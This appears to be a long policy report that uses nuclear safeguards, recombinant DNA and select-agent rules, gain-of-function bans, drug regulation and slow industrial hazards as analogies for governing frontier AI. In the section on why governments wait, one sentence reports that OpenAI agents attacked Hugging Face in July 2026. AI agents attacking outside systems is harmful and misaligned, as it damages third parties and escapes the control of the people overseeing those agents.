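The limit on enrichment was stricter than it looks, because most of the work comes early. Enrichment removes uranium-238, the heavier and more common kind. For every atom of uranium-235 there remain

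- about 140 atoms of uranium-238 in natural uranium
- 26 at 3.67 percent enrichment
- fewer than one at 60 percent
- about one-ninth of an atom, on average, at 90 percent, the level usual for bombs.

The limits also supported one another. The permitted stock contained about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity, so Iran could not have made a bomb from it without also enriching a good deal of fresh uranium. American officials estimated that the agreement lengthened the time Iran would need to produce material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

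Besides Natanz, inspectors monitored the uranium mills and the workshops that made centrifuge parts, because a secret plant would need supplies from both. This monitoring was planned to last 25 years at the mills and 20 at the workshops. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, a procedure lasting at most 24 days would settle the dispute.

The negotiators also ensured that Russia or China could not use a veto to protect Iran from UN sanctions. If any party complained of a serious violation, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto.

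The agency repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits. President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, arguing that the limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles. A year later Iran began to exceed the limits step by step. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and reached 60 percent enrichment that April. By June 2025 it had about 441 kg of uranium at that level. Roughly 42 kg of such uranium contains 25 kg of uranium-235, about enough for one bomb, so Iran had enough for about ten bombs if it enriched the uranium further.

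On June 12, 2025, the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day. On June 22 American aircraft bombed Natanz and Fordow, and an American submarine fired cruise missiles at a third site, Isfahan. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions in August, and Russia and China could not stop it. In November the agency reported that it had been unable to verify Iran's stock of enriched uranium for five months.

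Critics of the agreement were right that Iran kept the knowledge to expand quickly, and that most limits would have ended by 2031. Still, Iran kept to the limits for as long as it had something to gain from them, and outsiders knew what it possessed. The strikes wrecked buildings and machines, but outsiders knew less about the uranium afterwards than they had the week before. Bombing data centres to enforce an AI treaty would probably cause a similar loss of information.

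### How many countries built the bomb

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now: the five powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. North Korea is the only country to have built a nuclear weapon after joining the treaty as a non-nuclear state.

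That record is much better than Kennedy feared, but the treaty is not the only reason. Kennedy was arguing for a test ban and had reason to stress the danger. Countries that did not want a bomb were the most likely to join, so their compliance is weak evidence that the treaty worked. Many relied on American protection, and in the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons work. Supplier countries also tightened their export rules after India's 1974 test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied.

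The rules probably made the most difference to governments that were undecided about building a bomb. A country is less tempted to build one if it can see that its neighbour isn't. Argentina and Brazil, once suspicious rivals with military nuclear projects, now inspect each other through a joint agency, as Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024) notes. When a government was determined to have a weapon, inspections mostly made the work slower and more expensive and gave other countries time to react, though sometimes none of them used that time well.

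### Uranium, chips and weights

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews scholars' comparisons of AI with nuclear technology and finds that they tend to draw cautionary lessons from the Baruch Plan's failure. Signore Galilei suggests that a powerful monopoly may be much harder to achieve than partial, targeted enforcement. What happened after 1946 fits that view.

Like enriched uranium, chips are physical goods that only a few very expensive plants can make, and inspectors can count, seal and track them from the factory. The lesson from Iraq also applies, since a register of declared data centres is of little use without a way to look for undeclared ones. The Iran agreement suggests monitoring the supply chain as well as the site.

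Most of the differences between nuclear technology and AI make AI harder to control. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that governments owned and paid for early nuclear technology, while private companies lead in AI and would continue regardless of what governments did. AI was already a major commercial technology when they wrote in 2021, whereas the economic value of atomic power was still uncertain in 1946. A limit on AI chips would also affect products that more than a billion people use, while a ban on private uranium mines upset few voters.

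They also argue that people can understand the danger of a bomb more easily than the risk of an AI accident, and that the world had seen two cities destroyed before the talks began. The military value of nuclear weapons also levels off. Once a country is sure it can retaliate after an attack, extra bombs add little, so it can accept a limit. AI has no obvious point at which more ability stops being useful, which makes any cap harder to agree on.

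The agency has been able to use 8 kg as its significant quantity for decades because the physics of a bomb has barely changed, but an equivalent threshold for training compute would have to be lowered every few months as algorithms improved. Inspectors would also lack the kind of evidence that uranium dust provides, because a data centre that has finished a forbidden training run and erased its disks may leave no trace of it.

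Nuclear material accounting is least suited to model weights. Plutonium can't be copied, so 8 kg that goes missing leaves a gap in the accounts, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. If inspectors return to Iran, they can look for 441 kg of uranium and know when they have found it all. Inspectors searching for a leaked model could never be sure they had found every copy.

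## Rules for dangerous biological research since 1974

Bacteria and viruses multiply, so a thief who takes a drop from a vial can grow as much as he likes, and the laboratory may never notice the loss. This makes them a closer analogy to model weights than plutonium is. In the United States, scientists and officials restricted genetic engineering in the 1970s, before it had hurt anyone. But Congress did not require laboratories to register their stocks of the most dangerous germs until after someone had mailed anthrax to newsrooms and senators.

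### The moratorium and Asilomar

By 1973 biologists could cut DNA and join pieces from different species to make recombinant DNA. They copied it by putting it into the bacterium *E. coli*, some strains of which live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, had already held back from one line of work with tumour-virus genes after a colleague warned that it might endanger laboratory staff, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

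On July 26, 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked colleagues throughout the world to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, or that would attach DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Some were delaying their own work, including Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had put a resistance gene into *E. coli* the year before. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine says everyone complied.

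In February 1975, 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should follow the moratorium. They included 52 foreign scientists from 15 countries, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* recommended that most of the work go ahead, with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated risk. The participants wanted to keep deferring a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

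### Four levels of containment

In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on these proposals. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, which corresponded roughly to the four levels of risk proposed at Asilomar.

| Risk (Asilomar) | NIH level | Main precautions | Example from the Asilomar statement |
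|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | P1 | Lab coats, disinfection, no eating or smoking | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | P2 | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets | Putting DNA from cold-blooded animals into bacteria |
| Moderate | P3 | Lower air pressure inside, so that air flows in and not out; gloves; more work in cabinets | Putting DNA from mammals into bacteria |
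| High | P4 | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of all air and waste | Making a very virulent human germ resistant to more drugs |

NIH also required biological containment, which meant using bacteria that could hardly live outside the laboratory. At the middle of three levels, only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive there. A dense culture contains roughly a billion bacteria per millilitre, so the number of survivors after a spill would be about:

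- 10^9 ÷ 10^8 = 10 for one millilitre
- 10^13 ÷ 10^8 = 100,000 for 10 litres

Weakened bacteria protected well against a small accident but much less well against a large one, which helps to explain the limit on volume.

Few institutions could afford a P4 laboratory, the strictest containment level, so some experiments could be done in only a handful of places, though there was no official list of permitted sites. The first P4 laboratory for recombinant DNA research opened in Frederick, Maryland, according to the National Library of Medicine. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to copy the human insulin gene flew to a British military research centre to use its high-containment laboratory. Genentech produced human insulin before they did by building the gene chemically, a method subject to looser rules.

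### Rules attached to grants

NIH funds research but has little power to police it, so it made following the guidelines a condition of its grants. The first version bound only research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982), so a company that took no NIH money could legally ignore it. This gap mattered little at first, because NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could cut off funding to anyone who disobeyed. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the results and started again.

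Congress considered several bills to extend the rules to everyone but passed none. Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted an ordinance in 1977 that covered every laboratory in the city, including those at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

NIH had almost no data on the danger when it issued the guidelines. Its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) acknowledged that confidence in them rested "essentially upon the judgment of scientists". Specialists at a 1977 meeting concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not plausibly become an epidemic germ. Researchers in the Frederick P4 laboratory then put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into the bacteria and gave them to mice. The virus was far less infectious in this form than on its own. NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages from 1979, and within a few years most experiments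 needed only ordinary precautions.

From the start, the guidelines included a procedure for revising the rules, and the new evidence happened to support loosening them. Compute thresholds for AI, by contrast, need to get stricter over time.

NIH now wants to replace the guidelines, and it took comments on a draft policy until October 19, 2026. The draft would cover natural germs and toxins as well as altered organisms, but it would still apply only to institutions that NIH supports, according to NIH's (2026) comparison of the old and new rules. Private money pays for much more biotechnology than it did in 1976, so this limit now leaves out more research.

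### Plague by post

Congress eventually passed laws that bind everyone who handles the most dangerous germs. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio laboratory technician with ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a supplier in Maryland, using the letterhead of a laboratory he had made up. The supplier became suspicious when Harris telephoned to ask why the delivery was taking so long. Owning plague bacteria was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud.

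Congress responded in 1996 by ordering controls on transfers of listed germs and toxins, known as select agents. From 1997 both the sender and the recipient had to register. Harris had hurt nobody, so Congress acted before germs this dangerous had caused harm. A cult in Oregon had poisoned 751 people in 1984, but with salmonella, which is less dangerous. The law had a large gap, because a laboratory that had anthrax but never shipped it didn't have to tell the government.

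In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people and infected 17 others. Laws passed after the attacks, in 2001 and 2002, barred certain people, such as those with serious criminal convictions, from handling select agents and required every laboratory that held the agents to register.

A laboratory now has to tell the government which agents it wants, who will handle them, where and for what purpose. Inspectors visit before it can start, and the FBI checks each worker's records every three years. Every transfer needs approval in advance. The Federal Select Agent Program, which two federal departments run together, reported these figures for 2024:

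- 230 registered organisations, of which 181 could work at biosafety level 3 and 8 at level 4, the modern equivalents of P3 and P4
- 8,902 people with permission to handle the agents, and 18 refusals
- 196 inspections, with no registrations suspended or revoked
- no thefts, nine losses and 273 releases

Eight of the nine losses resulted from poor record-keeping, and in the ninth the laboratory found the missing material. A "release" includes a needle-stick or a spill outside a safety cabinet. None of the 273 releases in 2024 made anyone ill, and one worker fell ill in 2023, out of 215 reports. Unregistered laboratories, such as hospital laboratories that test a patient's sample before knowing what is in it, reported 190 of the 2024 releases. Registration can't prevent those accidents, because the germs arrive in patients' samples.

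The select agent system identifies who holds dangerous material, monitors them, confines the work to approved places and can shut a laboratory down. No law does all four for frontier AI. The select agent system also covers private companies, which make up 17 percent of the registered organisations. Some of the experiments that Berg's group wanted to postpone in 1974, such as making certain germs resistant to drugs, now need government approval when they involve a select agent.

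The federal select agent programme reports that no laboratory worker has died from work with select agents since it began in 2003, but in 2009 a researcher in Chicago died from a weakened strain of plague that the rules exempted. In 2015 the Pentagon discovered that an Army laboratory in Utah had been sending out live anthrax for about a decade, believing it was dead. Years of inspections had not revealed the mistake.

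Background checks would also have done little to prevent the anthrax mailings that prompted them. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at an Army laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A search for criminal convictions and similar disqualifications would probably have cleared him. After 2001, the government also spent heavily on defences against biological weapons. *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditor, found that laboratories working with dangerous germs had "proliferated". More people therefore had the kind of access Ivins had.

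### Gain-of-function research

A list of known germs is little help against new ones that scientists might create. In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin announced that they had made forms of bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Experiments that make a germ more dangerous, often to learn how it might evolve, are called gain-of-function research. Leading flu researchers agreed to pause this work in January 2012 and resumed it a year later, although the dispute over its risks had not been settled.

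In 2014, dozens of government laboratory workers may have been exposed to live anthrax, and scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom near Washington. That October, the Obama administration stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more dangerous. The Trump administration ended the pause in December 2017 and set up a federal panel to review such proposals. The panel saw only a handful in its first five years, partly because it depended on funding agencies to refer them.

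The Biden administration issued a broader policy in May 2024, to take effect a year later. On May 5, 2025, the day before it was due to start, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and to write a replacement within 120 days. They took 441. The result, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bans federal funding for research likely to produce any of seven outcomes if it could also seriously harm society. The outcomes include:

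- making a germ more harmful or easier to spread
- helping it to resist drugs, vaccines or detection
- changing which species it can infect
- recreating an extinct germ

Scientists first assess the risk of their own proposals, and their institutions certify the assessments. A single national panel then reviews borderline proposals, normally within 90 days, and may audit up to a quarter of those that scientists reported as having no such risk. Researchers who unexpectedly produce something dangerous must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, as can their institutions. The suspension ordered in 2025 stays in force until agencies have issued detailed guidance and set up the reviews.

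NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the policy the first explicit ban on such work. The American Society for Microbiology objects that its overly broad categories will hamper research on infectious diseases, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. That worry is reasonable because scientists often adapt a human virus to mice to test a vaccine, for instance, which changes the species it can infect. Whether the ban covers such work depends on how the panel interprets serious harm to society. The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the flexible review of borderline cases because no list could anticipate every risky experiment. He also points out that most of the seven categories appeared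 in an expert report in 2004, 22 years before the ban.

The ban is still a funding rule, so it applies to institutions that receive federal money for life sciences. These institutions must also report dangerous work that others pay for. Laboratories without federal life-science funding are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the ban, and the policy states that stopping them would take a new law. Purely computational work, such as designing a virus with AI, is mostly exempt until someone tries to make the result.

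This policy is hard to classify as coming before or after harm. The Trump administration blames the Covid-19 pandemic on a laboratory in Wuhan, China, and if that is right, the ban followed millions of deaths. But American intelligence agencies have disagreed about the virus's origin, and none has published conclusive evidence. The funding pause of 2014 is easier to classify as *before harm*, because the accidents that prompted it were warnings.

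### A ban without inspectors

Governments had meanwhile tried to ban biological weapons. President Nixon gave up the American programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. It forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins for use as weapons. The treaty came after Japan had killed thousands of Chinese people with such weapons during the Second World War.

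The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to make civilian medicines and vaccines.

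In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not demand to see the site, and some Western scientists accepted the Soviet explanation. The scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Two years later the American biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the site.

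The convention had some effect. The United States destroyed its stocks, and no government now openly claims a right to biological weapons. The ban probably restrained countries that had little interest in such weapons or feared exposure by a free press. But it gave cover to any government that could keep a secret, because its rivals had disarmed and nobody could check. Inspections might not have solved this, since vaccine factories use much of the same equipment as weapons plants and can quickly destroy a culture. But routine visits to Biopreparat would at least have forced Soviet officials to explain buildings that made little sense for medicine. Negotiators worked on an inspection system for years until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose American companies' secrets.

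### How much Asilomar proves

People who want scientists to regulate themselves often cite Asilomar. The participants voluntarily stopped valuable work before any accident and without a law requiring it. Time's *Doomsday* found no parallel for this since 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. That attempt soon failed because a group in Paris published anyway.

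Several conditions made restraint easier in 1974. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and many of the leading scientists knew one another. Most American laboratories depended on the same funder. The full moratorium lasted only about seven months, so scientists who observed it gave up little. They also hoped that cooperating would help them avoid stricter rules from Congress.

Commercial pressure came slightly later. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. When Genentech went public in 1980, NIH was already relaxing its rules. Scientists therefore never had to choose between a profitable industry and strong evidence of danger. Frontier AI companies must make safety decisions with billions of dollars already invested.

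The danger also turned out to be much smaller than Berg's group had feared. The moratorium was still reasonable, because nobody could have known this in 1974 and a short delay did little harm compared with the possible danger. James Watson, who signed the letter, nevertheless came to regret it. But because the experiments were mostly harmless, their safe resumption doesn't show that the scientists would have kept to a permanent ban on something dangerous and useful.

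No one can be sure that the whole world complied with the moratorium. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, but the Soviet weapons programme later developed drug-resistant plague and anthrax, work much like the experiments that the letter had asked everyone to postpone. The moratorium covered open research, where scientists want to publish and colleagues can see what they are doing.

A more recent warning from scientists was also followed by government restrictions. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to create such organisms, urged colleagues not to build mirror bacteria. These would be made of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, so human immune systems might not recognise them. The American funding ban of July 2026, 19 months later, includes mirror organisms. The scientists had estimated that making one was at least a decade away, so hardly anyone yet has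 a product or career that depends on them.

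## How often governments have acted before harm occurred

Medicines and industrial chemicals are a harder test than mirror bacteria of the claim that governments act on technological risks only after a disaster, because companies earned large sums from drugs and chemicals before anyone understood the danger. Governments usually do wait for a disaster before setting up a system of regulation, but officials wait much less consistently once the system exists.

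### The elixir deaths and the law of 1938

In 1937 an American company could sell a new medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. The S. E. Massengill Company wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, that children would swallow easily. Its chemist dissolved the powder in diethylene glycol, a chemical related to antifreeze, and checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell. It killed 105 patients, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*.

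The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not act against the company for selling an untested poison. It could legally seize the bottles only because the word "elixir" implied alcohol and the product contained none. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search. They recovered 234 of the 240 gallons the company had distributed, and the other six or so caused all the harm.

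A bill to reform the law had already languished in Congress for five years, according to the FDA. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (FDA Consumer, 1981) reports that most of the arguments over it were settled by 1937. Congress acted after the harm, and President Roosevelt signed the bill on June 25, 1938, about eight months after the deaths. The new law required manufacturers to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

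### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that Germans could buy without a prescription and that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had just joined. Under the 1938 law, the company could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the agency objected.

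Kelsey had no data showing that the drug was dangerous, as Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* points out, but the company had not convincingly shown that it was safe. She repeatedly declared the application incomplete and asked for more evidence, which restarted the 60-day review period each time, according to WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024). The FDA historian John Swann told The World (2013) that the company's evidence "looked more like testimonials". A Merrell executive pressed her with phone calls, letters and visits, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*.

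In early 1961 Kelsey read a report of nerve damage in British patients who had taken the drug, and asked for evidence that it would not harm a fetus. That November, doctors abroad linked the drug to babies born with missing or shortened limbs, and the company later withdrew its application.

WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports 17 such births in the United States and more than 2,500 in Germany. West Germany had about 55 million people and the United States about 180 million, so at the German rate the United States would have had roughly 8,200 cases (2,500 × 180 ÷ 55). The true number could have been much higher or lower, because American doctors might have prescribed the drug differently. Some of the American mothers had received it in trials, since the 1938 law let companies give unapproved drugs to doctors for testing with hardly any supervision.

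Kelsey's refusal counts against the claim that governments wait for disasters. She stopped American sales before anyone knew that the drug was already injuring babies in Europe. Congress had created the power she used in 1938, after an earlier disaster and with poisonous solvents in mind. The rule worked against a danger the legislators had not imagined because it covered every new drug and made the seller produce the evidence. The FRONTIER Act would instead put the burden on officials, who could stop an AI model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, a standard Kelsey could not have met in 1960.

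Newspapers reported her refusal in July 1962, and the story revived another stalled bill, which Senator Estes Kefauver had begun largely to attack high drug prices. The Kefauver–Harris amendments became law on October 10. They required companies to show that a drug is effective as well as safe, and to get patients' consent for trials. They also ended the rule that approved drugs by default after 60 days. This law came *after harm*, most of it in other countries.

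### Asbestos and other slow poisons

Harm from drug disasters appears within weeks or months, while many industrial chemicals take decades to kill. *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001 by the European Environment Agency, examines 14 slow-acting hazards, including asbestos, radiation and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The agency, which advises the European Union, asked each author to date the first credible warning and the main responses by regulators. A second volume in 2013 added 20 case studies, according to IISD (2013).

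Asbestos has the longest delay. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter in the 2001 volume, describes what followed. In 1899 a London doctor saw a 33-year-old man who said he was the only survivor of the ten people working in the room when he started. A French inspector reported about 50 deaths among textile workers in 1906. In 1930 a government study found lung disease in 66 percent of British workers who had spent at least 20 years in the industry.

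Britain adopted the world's first asbestos dust rules in 1931. They covered only parts of manufacturing, not the builders and insulation workers who used the product, and officials had brought only two prosecutions by 1968. Meanwhile, researchers showed that asbestos caused lung cancer, and then that a few months' exposure could cause mesothelioma, another deadly cancer. Britain banned all asbestos in 1998–99, by which time it was killing around 3,000 people there each year. A Dutch estimate suggests that banning asbestos in the Netherlands in 1965, when most experts had accepted the mesothelioma evidence, would have spared about 34,000 of 52,600 expected victims.

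The table compares asbestos with three other chemicals from the 2001 volume. PCBs are oils that manufacturers used in electrical equipment, and CFCs are gases they used in spray cans and refrigerators.

| Hazard | Early warning | An early restriction | A much stricter one | Years from warning to stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898 | 1931, British dust rules | 1998–99, British and EU bans | about 100 |
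| Benzene | 1897 | 1963, Italian ban on its use as a solvent | 1987, American workplace limit of 1 part per million | 90 |
| PCBs | 1930s | 1970s, Swedish restrictions | 1996, EU directive to eliminate them | about 60 |
| CFCs | 1974 | 1978, American ban in most spray cans | 1990, agreement to end their use | 16 |

Doctors in Sweden and France reported in 1897 that benzene destroyed bone marrow, according to Infante's *Benzene*. American regulators tried to impose a workplace limit of 1 part per million in 1978, but the Supreme Court struck it down in 1980 because they had not first shown that existing exposures posed a significant risk. They adopted the same limit seven years later. The law put the burden of proof on the government, so workers were exposed to higher levels while regulators gathered the evidence.

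When harm takes years to appear, an industry can also blame it on conditions that it says no longer exist. Asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear, and factories became cleaner in the meantime, so the industry could always say that its sick workers had breathed the dust of an earlier era and that current conditions were safe. Nobody could disprove the claim about current conditions for another generation. AI developers can make a similar argument about flaws that outsiders find in models they have since replaced, though with AI the next test comes within months.

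### The ozone treaty

The quickest response in the table was to CFCs, which were cheap, neither poisonous nor flammable, and had passed the usual safety tests. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift unchanged into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them down and releases chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, the gas that shields the ground from ultraviolet radiation. More radiation would then reach the ground, causing more skin cancer and damaging crops.

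Nobody had yet measured the ozone loss that the theory predicted. The American government still ordered an end to most CFC spray cans in March 1978, and the phase-out began that October, according to the Environmental Protection Agency press release *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). Spray cans had accounted for more than half of American CFC use, and the ban cut CFC use in spray cans by about 95 percent, according to a 1993 notice in the Federal Register. Together, those figures imply that the ban cut the country's total CFC use by nearly half.

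The ban was fairly painless because cheap substitutes existed. American emissions from spray cans had already fallen from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, as consumers boycotted the cans and companies switched to substitutes. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) describes a fierce campaign by the aerosol industry, in which one trade magazine suggested that Rowland and Molina were Soviet agents. Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands also enacted bans. Most of Europe did not, even though European companies sold CFC-free sprays in America.

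In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply every spring. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, testified to the Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that satellites had missed the drop because their computers automatically rejected readings so far below the models' predictions.

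The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987. Twenty-four countries and the European Commission signed it, and it required them to halve production and imports of the main CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998. Benedick calls the treaty preventive action rather than a response to harmful events. The Antarctic ozone hole did not fit existing theories, so the negotiators officially set it aside. Conclusive evidence that CFCs caused the hole came in March 1988, six months after the signing. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC use.

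Benedick's account is slightly oversimplified. NASA's colour maps of the ozone hole appeared in newspapers and in presentations to delegates well before the Montreal Protocol was agreed. One delegate later compared them to evidence that a judge strikes from the record after the jury has heard it. The 1978 spray-can ban is therefore the better example of action on theory alone. The treaty also counts as action before harm, because nobody had shown that the hole had injured people, although the hole was a spectacular warning.

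Waiting for clearer damage would have been dangerous. The concentration of chlorine over Antarctica roughly tripled, from 0.6 to 2 parts per billion, with no visible effect on ozone before the ozone collapsed. Researchers later concluded that merely holding chlorine steady would have made the hole permanent.

### Why governments wait

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge offered one explanation, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. CFCs are a good example, since they were in thousands of products before anyone suspected they were harmful.

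But the dilemma can't explain the differences in the table, because early knowledge did not lead to early action. Inspectors warned about asbestos while the industry was young, yet governments took a century to ban it. The warning about CFCs came about 40 years after their introduction, and governments took another 16 years to agree to end their use.

Visibility seems to explain more. *After Disaster* (1997), by the political scientist Thomas Birkland, studies "focusing events", which are sudden, fairly rare events that harm, or could harm, one place or group, and that officials and the public learn about at the same time. The elixir deaths were such an event, and Congress changed the law within eight months. Asbestos killed far more people, but one at a time, years after they had breathed the dust, and doctors often attributed the illness to something else. The maps from Antarctica made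 a slow chemical process seem more like a sudden accident.

Birkland found that disasters change policy mainly when organised groups are ready to use them, and both American drug laws began as bills that Congress had left unfinished. When OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a draft of the AI Kill Switch Act already existed. The attack was sudden and public, but it killed nobody, and more than four months later Congress has not passed the bill.

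The remaining explanation is that different people bear the costs of prevention and of inaction. The European Environment Agency observes that the costs of prevention are usually tangible, short-term and clearly allocated, while the costs of inaction are harder to see and fall later. Turner Brothers, Britain's biggest asbestos company, earned almost £9 million in 1965. In 1994 it arranged to pay up to £1 billion in claims. The managers and shareholders who would have lost money from a ban in the 1960s could object at once, while many of the people it would have saved did not yet know they were in danger.

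### Cases nobody records

None of this shows how often governments act in time, because successful prevention leaves little evidence. We know roughly how much harm Kelsey prevented only because Germany allowed the sale of thalidomide and the United States did not. No such comparison is possible for a danger that would affect the whole world. Programmers spent years repairing software that might have failed on January 1, 2000, and when little went wrong, many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary. Many would conclude the same if a government stopped an AI model that would have caused a catastrophe.

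The 2001 European volume can't be used to estimate a rate either, because its cases are all "false negatives", hazards that governments wrongly treated as harmless. The agency asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite mistake but received none that it considered suitable. It also acknowledges that the volume's authors had strong views and that most had taken part in the events they describe. Joe Farman, who wrote the chapter on ozone, had led the team that discovered the ozone hole. The authors' expertise makes the dates more reliable, but a collection of failures doesn't show whether governments failed in most cases or in one of a hundred.

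Surveys of technological restraint have the opposite bias, since they look for successes. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint has been, partly because historians pay less attention to technologies nobody built. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists technologies that people have slowed or avoided despite their apparent value, including human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear power.

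Governments have sometimes restricted a technology before it caused harm. In 1967 they banned nuclear weapons in orbit, before anyone had put one there. In 1995 they banned laser weapons designed to blind people, before armies had used them widely. In January 1998 the Council of Europe opened a treaty against human cloning for signature, less than a year after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell.

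Fear of harm does not clearly explain every abandoned project. American utilities stopped ordering nuclear power stations around the time of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, but Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second European volume, shows that the decline began earlier. By late 1975, companies had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors and cancelled nine, largely because of rising costs and weak demand for electricity. Andersen and colleagues credit warnings about ozone with stopping American plans for fleets of supersonic airliners, but Congress had already cut off money for the main project in 1971, when cost and noise were also serious objections.

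### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Governments that act early will sometimes act against a danger that does not exist. Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases in which critics had accused regulators of this. To count as a genuine false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions: officials had taken regulatory action, and later evidence had shown with at least "high confidence", a probability of 67 percent or more, that the suspected risk was absent. Only four cases qualified:

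- a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned
- the American mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976
- warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener, from 1977
- the FDA's reluctance to allow food irradiation, which kills germs

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks. Acid rain was counted as one because federal researchers found damage to mountain forests that critics had dismissed. In another third, the evidence was still uncertain or disputed. The rest included alarms that never led to regulation, such as the false claim that the measles vaccine causes autism.

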